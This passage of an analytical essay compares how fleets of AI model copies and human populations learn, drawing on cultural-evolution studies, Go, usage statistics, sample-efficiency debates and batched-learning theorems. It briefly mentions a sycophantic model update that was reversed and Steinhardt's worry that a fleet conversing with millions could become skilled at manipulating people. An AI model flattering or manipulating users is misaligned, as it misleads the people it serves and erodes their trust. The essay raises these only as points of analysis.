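Suppose someone finds that a model improved 30 times as fast over three months as a craft did over a century. If both followed Perreault's line for technologies, the shorter window alone would make the model look about 36 times faster, so the result would not be evidence that models learn faster. All three causes have counterparts in AI, since benchmark scores contain noise, they cannot rise above 100%, and developers sometimes reverse a change. OpenAI released and reversed a sycophantic update in April 2025, so a measurement over the whole month would hardly show it.

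The remedy is to measure both sides over the same interval. Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, could do this because charts come out every week. For most of the five decades, a number-one album took more than a month to reach the top. Now an album either debuts at number one or never gets there, and the number of albums that reach it has risen from about a dozen a year to about 40. A difference in the measurement interval cannot explain that acceleration. The equivalent for AI would be to compare what a fleet and a profession each learn in the same three months.

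### How a population learns more than its members do

Cumulative culture is knowledge that grows over generations because people learn from others and add to it. It needs innovation, copying and recombination: someone finds an improvement, often by luck, others copy it and start from there, and someone who knows two ideas from different sources combines them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call a society that learns this way a "collective brain" and argue that luck and recombination account for most of its large advances.

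The anthropologist Joseph Henrich built an influential model of why larger populations should be better at keeping and improving skills. People copying a difficult skill usually end up a little worse than their teacher, but a few end up better, and the next generation can copy those few. If one learner in a thousand surpasses the teacher, a village of 100 has about a 10% chance of producing such a person in each generation, while a town of 5,000 has a 99% chance. The model therefore predicts that the skill will improve in the town and slowly disappear from the village.

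The evidence that larger groups keep more complex skills alive is mixed. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* (Smolla and Akçay, 2019) cites laboratory experiments that support the idea, but also an experiment that found the opposite and historical studies that found no consistent link.

A large population may gain little from further growth because its members have to learn what the others discover. André and Baumard (2020), in *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, call this cultural interference. In a simplified version of their model, people split their time between discovering new knowledge, at 0.1 units per year of work, and learning from others, at 5 units per year, and everyone has to keep up with everything new. Ten people then discover a total of 0.85 units a year, a hundred discover 3.4 and a thousand discover 4.8. The total stays below 5 however many people join,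 because nobody can learn faster than that.

The total stock of knowledge also has a limit, since each generation has to learn the old material before it can add anything. André and Baumard compare this to a short story by Dino Buzzati, in which workers keep building the Eiffel Tower higher until climbing up and down takes the whole working day. In their basic model, the limit doesn't depend on population size. It rises if knowledge saves people time, as an elevator would have done for the workers, or if people specialise, as when most drivers benefit from the internal combustion engine without learning how it works.

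Modern science shows signs of such a slowdown. Beheim (2025) notes in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that innovation across the applied sciences has not kept pace with the growing number of scientists. But that could also happen because the easy discoveries come first.

### Structure and diversity

How people are connected can matter more than how many there are. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested this with a game in which players mix ingredients into potions. Players start with the same six ingredients and can follow either of two paths to stronger potions. The best potion requires the final products of both paths. In some groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each round, while in others, players worked in pairs and changed partners every few rounds. Only the groups that worked in pairs finished both paths and combined the final products.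 In the fully connected groups, an early success on one path tended to draw everybody onto it.

*Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* (Moser and Smaldino, 2023) simulated the same game with software agents. Larger groups found the best potion in fewer rounds but needed about as many total attempts as small groups, so each agent was no more productive. Sparsely connected groups did better than densely connected ones at every size. With the total number of agents fixed, many small cliques did better than a few large ones.

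Dense connections had an advantage in simulations by Smolla and Akçay, where people had to see a skill repeatedly before they could learn it. Densely connected groups became very good at a few skills, while sparse groups kept more skills at a lower standard. But dense groups took longer to adapt when the environment switched between rewarding expertise and rewarding variety. Smolla and Akçay's follow-up, *Pathways to cultural adaptation* (2023), let the value of each skill vary. Expertise in a few skills did best when those values were stable and very unequal, while variety did best when they changed often.

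Too much imitation can stop progress. Vidiella, Carrignon and colleagues (2022), in *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change*, modelled people who choose among options partly by quality and partly by popularity. Progress was fastest when people copied popular options slightly more than in proportion to their popularity. When the bias toward popular options was stronger, the population stayed stuck for long periods and then improved suddenly, because small improvements that hardly anyone used yet could not spread, and when the bias was very strong, the population stopped improving.

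These results come mostly from simulations and short games, and the simulations depend on assumptions about how people learn. Still, the results consistently show that sharing information too quickly can harm a group.

### Which limits apply to identical copies

Cultural interference should matter much less for a fleet than for people. Each person has to learn a discovery separately, and their children have to learn it again, whereas one update gives it to every copy in the fleet. The fleet's limit is how much one training run can absorb. Copying is also exact, so a fleet doesn't lose a little of a skill each time it is passed on, as Henrich's village does. It can still lose skills when new training overwrites old ones.

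Recombining ideas may also be easier for AI fleets. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe a dilemma for human groups. If everyone specialises, the group knows a great deal but its members struggle to understand each other, whereas people who all learn everything communicate easily but know little about each subject. A single set of weights can hold a lot of both medicine and engineering, so a model can combine ideas from the two fields without a doctor having to meet an engineer.

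Lack of diversity is a more serious problem for copies than for people. Copies of one model have the same habits, so a million of them will mostly try the same few ways to fix an error, while a million programmers with different training will try many. Different users and tasks lead the copies to somewhat different discoveries, but each update makes them all alike again, much as the fully connected players in the potion game all moved onto one path.

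The separate groups that did well remembered what they had found and built on it. Copies that share nothing during a three-month retraining cycle are separate too, but a copy that loses everything at the end of a session can't develop a tradition of its own. A developer would have to create variety on purpose, for example by coordinating what the copies explore, or rely on rival companies to train different models. None of these studies of human culture tested AI models, so how much a lack of variety hurts a real fleet is unknown.

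### Go: four centuries and forty days

Both kinds of learning have left a record in Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Beheim analysed 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, concentrating on the first two moves because they largely determine a game's family of openings. Players have tried 256 pairs of first moves, but eight pairs account for 90% of games.

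For more than two centuries, Go players in feudal Japan favoured a few openings that have since almost disappeared. Change sped up as Go became a profession and newspapers printed games, and in the early 1930s young professionals tried many new openings. Most of these fell out of use after the Second World War. Variety grew again in the 1970s and early 1980s, but fell to its lowest point in 2012, although there were more players than ever. Beheim found that variety peaked when there were about half as many players as today, and declined as many small communities merged into a few large ones. This fits the simulations, but players may also have dropped some openings because they were bad.

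Popularity and reputation also played a part. In 1996 the master Go Seigen criticised an eighth move that had become common and had a respectable record of wins. Professionals stopped playing it almost at once. They changed their practice far faster than doctors do, because trying a different move is easy.

The machine record is much shorter. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had trained partly on human games, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. After 40 days and about 29 million games, it reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which is used to predict the chance that one player will beat another. No human has exceeded 3,900, and the standard formula predicts that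 a player with that rating would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

At that pace, AlphaGo Zero played as many games in four hours as Beheim's database holds from four centuries. The database contains only a selection of games by strong players, so people have played far more in total. No person can learn from all of those games, whereas every game AlphaGo Zero played went into training one set of weights.

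Human Go players had nevertheless played the opening rather well. After 2016 they studied with programs stronger than any person, and the openings they chose shifted sharply in 2018. Within a few years the pace of change was back to normal, and the main families of openings were the same as before. Beheim concludes that people and machines had converged on similar openings, though his evidence is indirect because he left out games played by machines. The evidence from chess is more direct. AlphaZero, another self-taught program, came to prefer many of the same first moves as people, in roughly the same proportions. But the agreement covers only the first few moves. Other researchers found that professionals' decisions improved between 2018 and 2021, so players still had plenty to learn about the rest of the game.

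Go is about the most favourable case for machine learning. A computer can simulate it perfectly because the rules define the whole game. The result is clear and indisputable as soon as the game ends, and mistakes harm nobody. An opponent is always available and improves at the same rate as the learner. The game is also the same everywhere, so there is no local knowledge to learn. A model learning to edit podcasts or manage a laboratory has none of these advantages.

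AlphaGo Zero also had a short training cycle. Dozens of times a day, DeepMind produced a new candidate set of weights, tested it against the current best in a few hundred games, and used the winner to generate the next games. A fleet that serves users for three months between updates may gather more experience, but all of it reflects the same tendencies and mistakes.

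## Estimates of how much a fleet experiences and how much it learns from it

DeepMind counted the games AlphaGo Zero played. A comparable figure for a fleet that serves the public has to come from user counts and traffic reports, and much of the activity they measure may teach the model nothing.

In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt forecast what a leading language model would be like in 2030. He expected that its copies could do 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning in a day by sharing changes to their weights, as Hinton describes. That figure requires a million copies running at human speed, a number Steinhardt estimated in two ways.

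### Two routes to a million copies

Both routes need a figure for human speed. Steinhardt used 380 words (about 500 tokens) a minute, an estimate of how fast people think in words.

The first method starts with the computers that train the model. When training ends, the developer can run copies on the same machines, so the amount of computation used in training gives a rough idea of how many copies it can run. Steinhardt began with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Training it took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and running it takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ per token. The computation used in training is therefore enough for some 900 billion tokens, or 3,400 years of thinking at human speed.

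He then scaled this up to 2030, when he expected training to use 10²⁸ operations, about 33,000 times as many as GPT-3. Part of that growth would go into a larger model that costs more to run, so the number of tokens the budget could buy would grow only by the square root of 33,000, or about 180. GPT-3 was also four times larger than it should have been for its budget, and correcting for that adds a factor of four. The result is 2.5 million years of thinking. Steinhardt lowered it to 1.8 million because developers might run short of text, and gave a range of 400,000 to 10 million. If training takes 1.2 years, doing 1.8 million years of thinking in the same time requires 1.5 million copies. (The correction he describes for scarce text in fact gives nearer 1.4 million years, but that is still enough for more than a million copies.)

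The second method starts from the number of users. ChatGPT had about 13 million users a day in January 2023. Steinhardt assumed that each asked for a few minutes' worth of text, and put the total at about 50,000 days of human thinking per day, or five and a half minutes per user. He thought it fairly plausible that a later product would have 20 times as many users, about 250 million a day, which would bring the total to a million days of thinking per day.

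A million days is about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounded down to 2,500. Both methods count text rather than learning, and getting from one to the other requires assuming that a copy gains as much from a minute of work as a person does. Steinhardt considered whether training could absorb so much parallel data at once and expected little loss.

### Usage in 2026

User numbers reached Steinhardt's figure well before 2030. *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI's Adam Fry said in early November that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months before. Steinhardt's figure was for daily users, but if the average weekly user opens ChatGPT on one and a half days out of seven, it has more than 250 million users a day.

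Message counts allow a check on how much text those people receive. In July 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent about 2.5 billion messages a day. At the same rate, 1.2 billion users would send 4.3 billion a day. That is probably too low, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the product more often the longer they have had it. If a typical reply is 300 words, ChatGPT writes 1.3 trillion words a day, as much as 2.4 million copies would produce at Steinhardt's human speed. If a typical reply is only 100 words, it writes as much as about 800,000 copies would.

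Token counts give a much larger number. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's models now process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its API, the interface that lets other software call them. At 500 tokens a minute per copy, that is the work of nearly 64 million copies. *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration* (O'Shei, 2026) attributes a significant portion of the traffic to Google's own Search and Workspace products, but gives no breakdown. If so, some of the volume reflects how Google builds its products more than how many people bring it new problems.

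A more serious problem is that token counts include the same text each time a model reads it. Whenever a user or a tool adds something to a session, the software normally sends the model the whole session again. Suppose a coding agent takes 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. It reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 50,000 at the last, for a total of 1,275,000. The session contains only 50,000 tokens of distinct text, so the count overstates its content by a factor of about 25. The overstatement is worse in longer sessions, because the total grows with the square of the number of steps.

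### Humanity and one profession

A million copies running nonstop at human speed are equivalent to about 1.5 million people who sleep eight hours a night. That is the population of a large city, or about one in 5,000 of the people alive. Steinhardt's figure of 2,500 years a day is far below the roughly 22 million years that eight billion people live through every day.

Language gives a closer comparison. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours, that is 32,000 words per person and 256 trillion words, or about 340 trillion tokens, a day for eight billion people. For a profession, it is fairer to count only working hours, which gives each member 16,000 words in an eight-hour day.

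| Who or what | Tokens per day |
|---|---|
| Eight billion people, all waking hours | 340 trillion |
| Google's API traffic as reported | 46 trillion |
| Google's API traffic if it overstates distinct text 25 times | 1.8 trillion |
| ChatGPT's replies, at 300 words each | 1.7 trillion |
| 30 million software engineers at work | 640 billion |
| A profession of one million at work | 21 billion |

Humanity takes in about seven times as much language as passes through Google's API, even when tokens count again each time they are reread, and nearly 190 times as much when each text counts once. Including the other large developers would narrow the gap, but it would combine fleets that do not share weights.

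A fleet compares much better with a single profession than with all of humanity. Google's API traffic, divided by 25, would match everything that a profession of a million people reads and hears at work if just over 1% of that reduced traffic concerned the profession. For the world's software engineers, the share would need to be about 35%, which is high but not absurd for a fleet used mainly for programming. So the claim that a fleet outpaces any human population is false for humanity as a whole but plausible for most professions.

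The human figures contain repetition too. If a million people watch the same news bulletin, it is counted a million times, and colleagues spend much of the day telling each other things one of them already knew. People also don't pool what they hear. The comparison shows only how much raw material each side has to learn from.

### From interactions to lessons

A developer can't train on all of that material, first because it lacks permission to use some of it. OpenAI trains on chats from personal ChatGPT plans unless the user opts out. By default, it excludes business plans and API traffic, and Anthropic has similar exclusions. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 9 million paying business users in February 2026, so business terms covered about 1% of users.

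They cover much more than 1% of the work useful for learning a job. An accountant who uses a company account all day generates more material than someone who asks for a recipe once a week, and companies that build agents usually call a model through an API. The developer can therefore train most freely on casual conversation and has the least access to the long office tasks that Patel wants models to learn.

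The second limit is the signal that marks which responses were good. This may be a test that passes or fails in programming, or a user in conversation who presses a feedback button, corrects the model or rephrases the same question. Many users just leave, which could mean the reply was perfect or useless.

The third limit is repetition, which brings the diminishing returns that Patel expects from adding copies.

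No developer has published all three rates, so the percentages below are illustrative. The generous column describes a consumer product whose users rarely opt out and often react clearly to what it does. The strict column describes a product with many business customers, few clear reactions and very repetitive use.

| Interactions that remain | Generous | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may train on them | 80% | 30% |
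| Of those, they carry a usable signal | 10% | 1% |
| Of those, they are not near-duplicates | 50% | 5% |
| Share left after all three steps | 4% | 0.015% |

For a fleet of a million copies, the generous column leaves the useful experience of 40,000 copies, and the strict column leaves the useful experience of 150. These results differ by a factor of more than 250, although no single step looks extreme.

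Applying the strict column to 4.3 billion messages still leaves about 650,000 distinct, usable interactions a day. A person who met one new problem every working day would need about 65 forty-year careers to meet that many. The fleet therefore has enough problems to learn from if the model can learn each one from a single example.

### Copies do not choose what they practise

The discounts above concern the amount of experience, but a commenter on Steinhardt's forecast objected to the kind, arguing that 2,500 years of answering questions would not resemble the same time spent studying. A person who sets out to learn a subject looks for gaps in their own knowledge, follows one question for months, and tries to connect ideas that seemed unrelated. A copy that answers questions does none of this and instead handles whatever the next user asks.

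The commenter added that users tend to give a model the tasks they expect it to do well. If people learn that a model is bad at reading architectural drawings, they stop asking it to read them. The fleet then gets less and less experience with the skill it lacks, however many users it has.

Both points seem right for chatbots, though the second has an exception. Users also try new things after each release, partly because they don't know what has improved, and in OpenAI's data, people use ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks over time. Agents that run experiments or search through a codebase explore more than a chatbot does, but they still do so for a task someone else set. A developer could have copies practise on the model's known weaknesses, which would be ordinary training and need no users.

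The objection is weaker when the skill is conversation itself. Steinhardt pointed out that a model talking with a million people gains 114 years of experience with humans in an hour, and he feared that it could become very good at manipulating them. Con artists get good by practising on hundreds of people. A fleet gets this kind of practice in its ordinary work, and users often provide feedback in their next message by agreeing or objecting. Whether the model learns to be helpful or persuasive depends on what the developer rewards.

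### Patel's millionfold gap

Patel thinks models are extraordinarily bad at sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A person who takes in 2,000 words an hour gets about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold, but his figures allow a wide range. The ratio would be 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and a million for one trained on 200 trillion.

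Patel finds similar gaps outside language. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's 16 previous years of seeing and moving, Patel thinks self-driving cars from Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times more data. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work.

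One objection Patel answers is that evolution trained the human brain for hundreds of millions of years, so a model starting from random weights has to catch up. He replies that the human genome is too small to hold a trained brain. It takes up about three gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model fills terabytes. Evolution may instead have found good settings for learning and good goals to learn from, with the learning itself still taking place within one lifetime.

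Another objection is that people see, hear and touch as well as read. Patel estimates that counting all the senses would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the person's total is 100 billion and the model's is 100 trillion, the model has a thousand times as much data, not a million times. But blind and deaf people miss much of that sensory data and are just as intelligent, so Patel doubts that it accounts for human ability. His reply is persuasive about general intelligence, but a skill such as driving depends on sight, so the larger count is fairer there.

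The third objection is that models are still smaller than brains, and larger models learn more from each token. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion connections and leading models at roughly 5 trillion weights. He answers with the formula from a 2022 DeepMind study known as Chinchilla, which predicts a model's error, L, from its number of weights, N, and its training tokens, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

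E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their experiments. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited data. An infinitely large model would remove the second term, so the developer could reach the same total error with less data.

Increasing model size can reduce the data needed only by a limited factor. When a developer splits its computing budget optimally between size and data, the formula implies that the size penalty is β/α times the data penalty. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so its data penalty could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the total. The amount of data it needs falls by that factor raised to the power 1/β. With the study's values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is about 8.5 times. A later correction of the constants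 makes it about 7, and Patel rounds it to 10. All three figures are far below a thousand or a million.

The calculation is sound for models that fit the formula, but it doesn't cover models with a different design or way of learning. Patel himself concludes that people are on a different curve.

### Why the gap may be smaller

People usually bring prior knowledge to a new task. In a 2018 experiment, Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game with ladders, keys and monsters. Players finished it in under two minutes, but took more than 20 when the graphics were changed to make the objects unrecognisable. They could still learn as well as before, but could no longer use what they already knew about ladders and keys. A newly created program never had that knowledge.

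Some programs do learn quickly within a narrow field. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, learns Atari games from the equivalent of two hours of practice at each. Its average and median scores both beat the human baseline, although it still did badly at games that demand long exploration. It builds a model of the game and tries out moves inside it, so it needs less experience but more computation for each move. Developers of language models have made little use of this method, partly because nobody has a simulation of office work as good as the one a program can learn for a video game.

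Developers have also had little reason to limit how much text they train on, because new text was cheap. Experiments have found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. So only part of the millionfold ratio reflects what a model needs, and the rest reflects what developers found convenient. The same is true of self-driving cars, where the software has to fit on a computer inside the car and developers use more data to make up for a small model.

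These points narrow the gap but don't close it. Nobody can yet produce a competent driver by training a general learning program on 16 years of video and then giving it 20 hours of driving practice.

Another reply, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts Patel's number. It describes initial training as grotesque, with gigawatts of power and a thousand attempts at each task to teach one skill, but argues that the comparison measures "the wrong loop". The trillions of tokens took the model from random weights to a broad command of language, science and programming. An update to a fleet in use starts with that knowledge and has to add only what is new.

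A model that already knows twenty programming languages may need far less material to learn another than it needed for the first, much as a person does. An estimate of how many more examples a model needs than a person could therefore be far too high if it is based on initial training. For a fleet, the relevant estimate would come from giving a trained model and an educated adult the same new subject and counting the examples each needs.

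Patel disagrees. He writes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but even a trained model does. For each skill, developers pay at least hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes, and the model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. As evidence, he cites job advertisements and the billions of dollars that suppliers of such data earn each year. This is good evidence that developers buy a lot of data, but weaker evidence of how much a model requires. A company selling to a billion people will keep buying examples as long as the product improves, long after a competent employee would have stopped studying.

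Patel also doesn't think poor sample efficiency makes training a bad investment. Nobody would pay to train a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. But a model's developer can spread the cost of that training over billions of sessions.

### How much a model can learn from success or failure

The kind of signal a fleet receives also limits what it can learn. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out the size of this limit in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He measured it in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

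In initial training, the model predicts each next token and then receives the correct one. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes at most about 16 bits. The model soon learns which tokens are common and which tend to follow others, so each new token gives it less information, and Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits per token for most of training. As a check, he divides GPT-4's size, which he puts at about 10¹² weights, or 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its roughly 10¹³ tokens of training text, which also gives 3 bits per token.

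In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a result, which carries at most one bit of information. A reasoning problem that takes 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than ordinary text. An agent task that takes a million tokens yields about three million times less per token than ordinary text.

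A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information on average, and it reaches that maximum only when the model passes the task half the time. If the model passes 99% of the time, the result is almost always the expected one and carries only 0.08 bits on average. As a model gets better at the work its users give it, the model learns less from each success.

Ord cautions that his figures are ceilings on the information available, and a model may learn less than that in either kind of training. Partial marks can carry more than one bit. Some bits are also worth more than others. Knowing whether a program works, for example, is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in mathematics and programming despite the low numbers. Ord guesses that it gives a model great depth in the areas developers choose, without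 the breadth that came from predicting text about everything.

This comparison looks more favourable for a fleet than for a training centre. Ord weighs the information gained against the computation needed to produce the tokens, but a fleet's copies have already produced their tokens for customers. The developer needs additional computation only for the update.

User ratings provide little information, even across billions of messages. If 1% of 4.3 billion daily messages receive a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the ratings carry at most 43 million bits, about as much as a model gets from 14 million tokens of ordinary text, or roughly a hundred novels. A rating carries at most one bit, while a 40-word explanation of what went wrong could carry around 160, assuming about 3 bits per token. A developer that learns from what its users write could therefore learn much more from the same number of conversations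 than one that uses only their ratings.

### From a million people to one

Sample efficiency affects the answer more than any of the usage figures. If a model needs a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn the same thing, a million copies learn as much as a thousand people, and if it needs a million times as much, they learn as much as one person. Patel's calculation can reasonably support either ratio, depending largely on whether sight and touch count as part of a person's training.

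The table applies each gap to a million copies over a 90-day retraining cycle, first counting all their experience and then applying the two discounts. Each entry is how long a person thinking around the clock would need to learn as much.

| Experience that the developer can use | No gap | Thousandfold gap | Millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 247,000 years | 247 years | 90 days |
| 4% | 9,900 years | 10 years | 4 days |
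| 0.015% | 37 years | 2 weeks | 20 minutes |

Ten years of learning every three months would make a model a formidable colleague, while twenty minutes would be hard to notice. The estimate in the bottom right corner is probably too pessimistic, because it counts some of the same waste twice. The text that developers use for initial training is full of repetition and passages that teach little, so the millionfold ratio already includes those losses. A developer that filters its transcripts down to the distinct and useful ones should need fewer of them per lesson. The estimate in the top left corner is what Steinhardt's forecast implies over 90 days, and it assumes that a model learns as efficiently as a person from every conversation.

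A fleet can also learn from common problems much sooner than from rare ones, a difference that an average over all lessons hides. Suppose updating the weights takes a thousand examples where a person needs one, and every one of ChatGPT's 4.3 billion daily messages is available for training. An error that appears in one message in a million turns up 4,300 times a day, so the developer has enough examples within a day. An error that appears in one message in a billion turns up about four times a day, so collecting a thousand examples takes almost eight months. If updating the weights takes a million examples instead, collecting them takes almost eight months for the more common error and more than 600 years for the rarer one.

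## Mathematical results on learners that update rarely

The estimates so far add up a fleet's experience over a retraining cycle, but they don't show whether more experience per cycle can make up for fewer cycles. For example, a developer that retrains four times a year could double its fleet or keep the same fleet and retrain eight times. Computer scientists have studied this trade-off in simplified problems, where they can prove how many updates a learner needs. A handful of updates works almost as well as constant updating in some of these problems, but in others no realistic amount of extra experience makes up for the missing updates.

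### Repeated choices with unknown payoffs

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the payoff of the option it picked. Each option has a fixed average payoff, which the learner doesn't know at the start. A doctor choosing between two treatments for one patient after another faces a bandit problem, and so does a model that can answer a common request in ten different styles.

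The usual measure of performance is regret, the total payoff from always picking the best option minus the learner's total payoff. If the best style satisfies 80% of users, a learner that gives 1,000 users a style that satisfies only 70% has an expected regret of 100 satisfied users.

In the ordinary bandit problem, the learner sees each payoff before it picks again. In the batched version, it sees the payoffs only after a whole batch of picks, much as a fleet keeps the same weights throughout a retraining cycle. Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* that over T picks, a number of updates proportional to log T is enough to match updating after every pick, up to a constant factor.

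The logarithm grows very slowly. In base 2, it is about 20 for a million choices and about 30 for a billion, so a learner that makes a billion choices needs only about 50% more updates than one that makes a million.

The learner achieves this result by elimination. In each batch, it tries every remaining option equally often, then drops any that did clearly worse than the best one and makes the next batch longer by a fixed factor. If that factor is two, each remaining option gets 2 tries in the first batch, 4 in the second and 8 in the third, and 20 batches are enough for a million picks. The learner drops bad options while the batches are still short. The options left in the long batches are nearly as good as the best one, so picking them loses little.

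Most of the benefit comes from the first few updates. With M batches and T picks, the guaranteed limit on regret contains the factor T^(1/M). For a million picks, this factor is 1,000 with two batches, 10 with six and about 2 with twenty.

Sometimes even fewer updates are enough. *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that tailor each choice to the individual, as a doctor does when treatments suit some patients better than others. If the relevant features vary randomly from case to case, the learner needs a number of batches proportional to log log T, where T is the number of cases, to match constant updating on the hardest such problems. With base-2 logarithms, log log T is between 4 and 5 for both a million and a billion cases.

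With 10 features and 100 million cases, the regret under their formula is about 10 times that of constant updating for two batches, 2.7 times for three and 1.6 times for four, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner can always pick the option that looks best, without experimenting on purpose, because random differences between cases provide the variety it learns from.

### Fixed calendars and changing worlds

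These results depend on when the updates happen, which weakens their apparent support for quarterly retraining. The elimination method starts with tiny batches, whereas a developer that retrains every quarter serves a quarter of the year's users before its first update.

*Batched Neural Bandits* (Gu, Karbasi and colleagues, 2021) compared self-timed and evenly spaced updates for a learner that predicts payoffs with a neural network. A learner that updated whenever the cases since its last update had added enough new information needed a number of updates proportional to log T, where T is the total number of picks, to keep its regret close to that of a constantly updating learner. With evenly spaced updates, it needed about √T, which is 1,000 for a million picks and about 32,000 for a billion. A learner with M equal batches gets no feedback during the first T/M picks. Even a constantly updating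 learner has a regret of around √T in this problem, so this initial period adds little regret only if T/M is no larger than about √T, which requires at least about √T batches.

Developers can avoid part of this loss by first running a small trial, which works like a short first batch. OpenAI, for example, ran an A/B test before its April 2025 update.

A changing world is harder for learners that update rarely. Esfandiari and colleagues proved this with an example in which two options pay nothing until a random moment, when one of them starts to pay 1 per pick until the end. The learner can't react until its current batch ends. On average, half a batch remains when the payoffs start, and the learner can only guess which option to pick, so it misses half of the payoffs in the rest of that batch. With T picks split into M equal batches, the expected regret is therefore T/(4M), and unequal batches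 increase it.

A fleet that retrains quarterly loses about 23 days' worth of payoffs for each such change, while one that retrains every five hours loses 75 minutes' worth. Adding copies doesn't shorten the delay, because every copy waits for the same update. Doubling the number of copies doubles T, and therefore the total loss.

Esfandiari and colleagues show that if payoffs can change in any way at any time, the number of updates a learner needs grows with √T, even if it can choose when to update. Han and colleagues show a similar contrast for individual cases. An adversary that chooses the cases can keep presenting kinds that the learner has no feedback on yet, so log log T updates are no longer enough, and the number needed again grows with √T.

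Most real change is milder. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) covers a world where only a small share of the rules changes from one period to the next. The learner keeps a separate record for each rule and uses data from earlier periods, going back as far as the data remain consistent. If at most 5% of the rules change each time, it needs data from only about the last 20 periods. Quadrupling the observations per period halves its average shortfall.

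Extra experience helps in such a world because most old lessons remain true. But the guarantee at that rate of change covers only worlds with up to 40 distinct situations, and the learner updates after every observation within a period, which a fleet with frozen weights can't do. For developers, the result is more useful as a guide to which old transcripts to keep than as a reason to retrain rarely.

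### Tasks with successive stages

A bandit's choice takes one step, but many jobs take a long series of steps in which early mistakes prevent the worker from reaching the later ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked how many updates a learner needs for such tasks in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*.

They call one complete attempt at the task an episode. A deployment is a period in which the learner follows one fixed policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, and collects many episodes. It corresponds to one retraining cycle. The deployment complexity is the number of deployments the learner needs before it has a policy that is close to the best possible. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case,

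K = Ω(H/⌈log_d(NH)⌉)

K is the number of deployments, H is the number of steps in the task, N is the number of episodes in each deployment, and d is the number of features the learner uses to describe a situation and an action. Ω means that K grows at least in proportion to the expression, and the half-brackets mean rounding up.

The amount of experience, N, appears only inside a logarithm. To see why, suppose a combination lock has 100 dials with ten positions each, and an attempt ends at the first wrong dial. A million attempts are enough to try every setting of the first six dials, so one of them gets past all six. The learner then knows the first six numbers but hardly anything about later dials. It needs a new policy that starts with those six numbers before it can explore the next few. With a billion attempts per round, it would get past nine dials instead of six.

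Huang and colleagues describe this as pushing an information boundary forward by a few steps per deployment. They give the example of a medical treatment in several stages. If the first stage doesn't help, patients may refuse to continue, leaving doctors with too few cases to learn what works in the second. In the video game Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, a beginner never sees a screen with most of the bricks gone.

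The formula gives slightly more progress per round than the lock. For a task with H = 100 steps and d = 10 features, a million episodes per deployment makes NH 100 million. Its logarithm in base 10 is 8, and the expression equals 12.5. With a billion episodes, a thousand times as many, the logarithm is 11 and the expression equals about 9.1, so the number of rounds falls by only about a quarter.

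| Cycle time | A million episodes per cycle (12.5 rounds) | A billion episodes per cycle (9.1 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 3.1 years | 2.3 years |
| Five hours | 2.6 days | 1.9 days |

Shortening the cycle from three months to five hours saves about three years, while multiplying the experience by a thousand saves ten months at most.

The table illustrates the trade-off but does not predict how long any real skill takes to learn. The theorem leaves out constants, so the true minimum could be several times higher or lower than 12.5. The same paper gives a method that needs H deployments, or 100 in this example, as long as every part of the task is reasonably reachable. That would take 25 years with quarterly cycles or three weeks with five-hour cycles.

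In principle, a learner could try every combination in a single deployment and need no further rounds. But a lock with 100 dials has 10^100 combinations, so the theorem limits N to amounts that don't grow exponentially with the length of the task.

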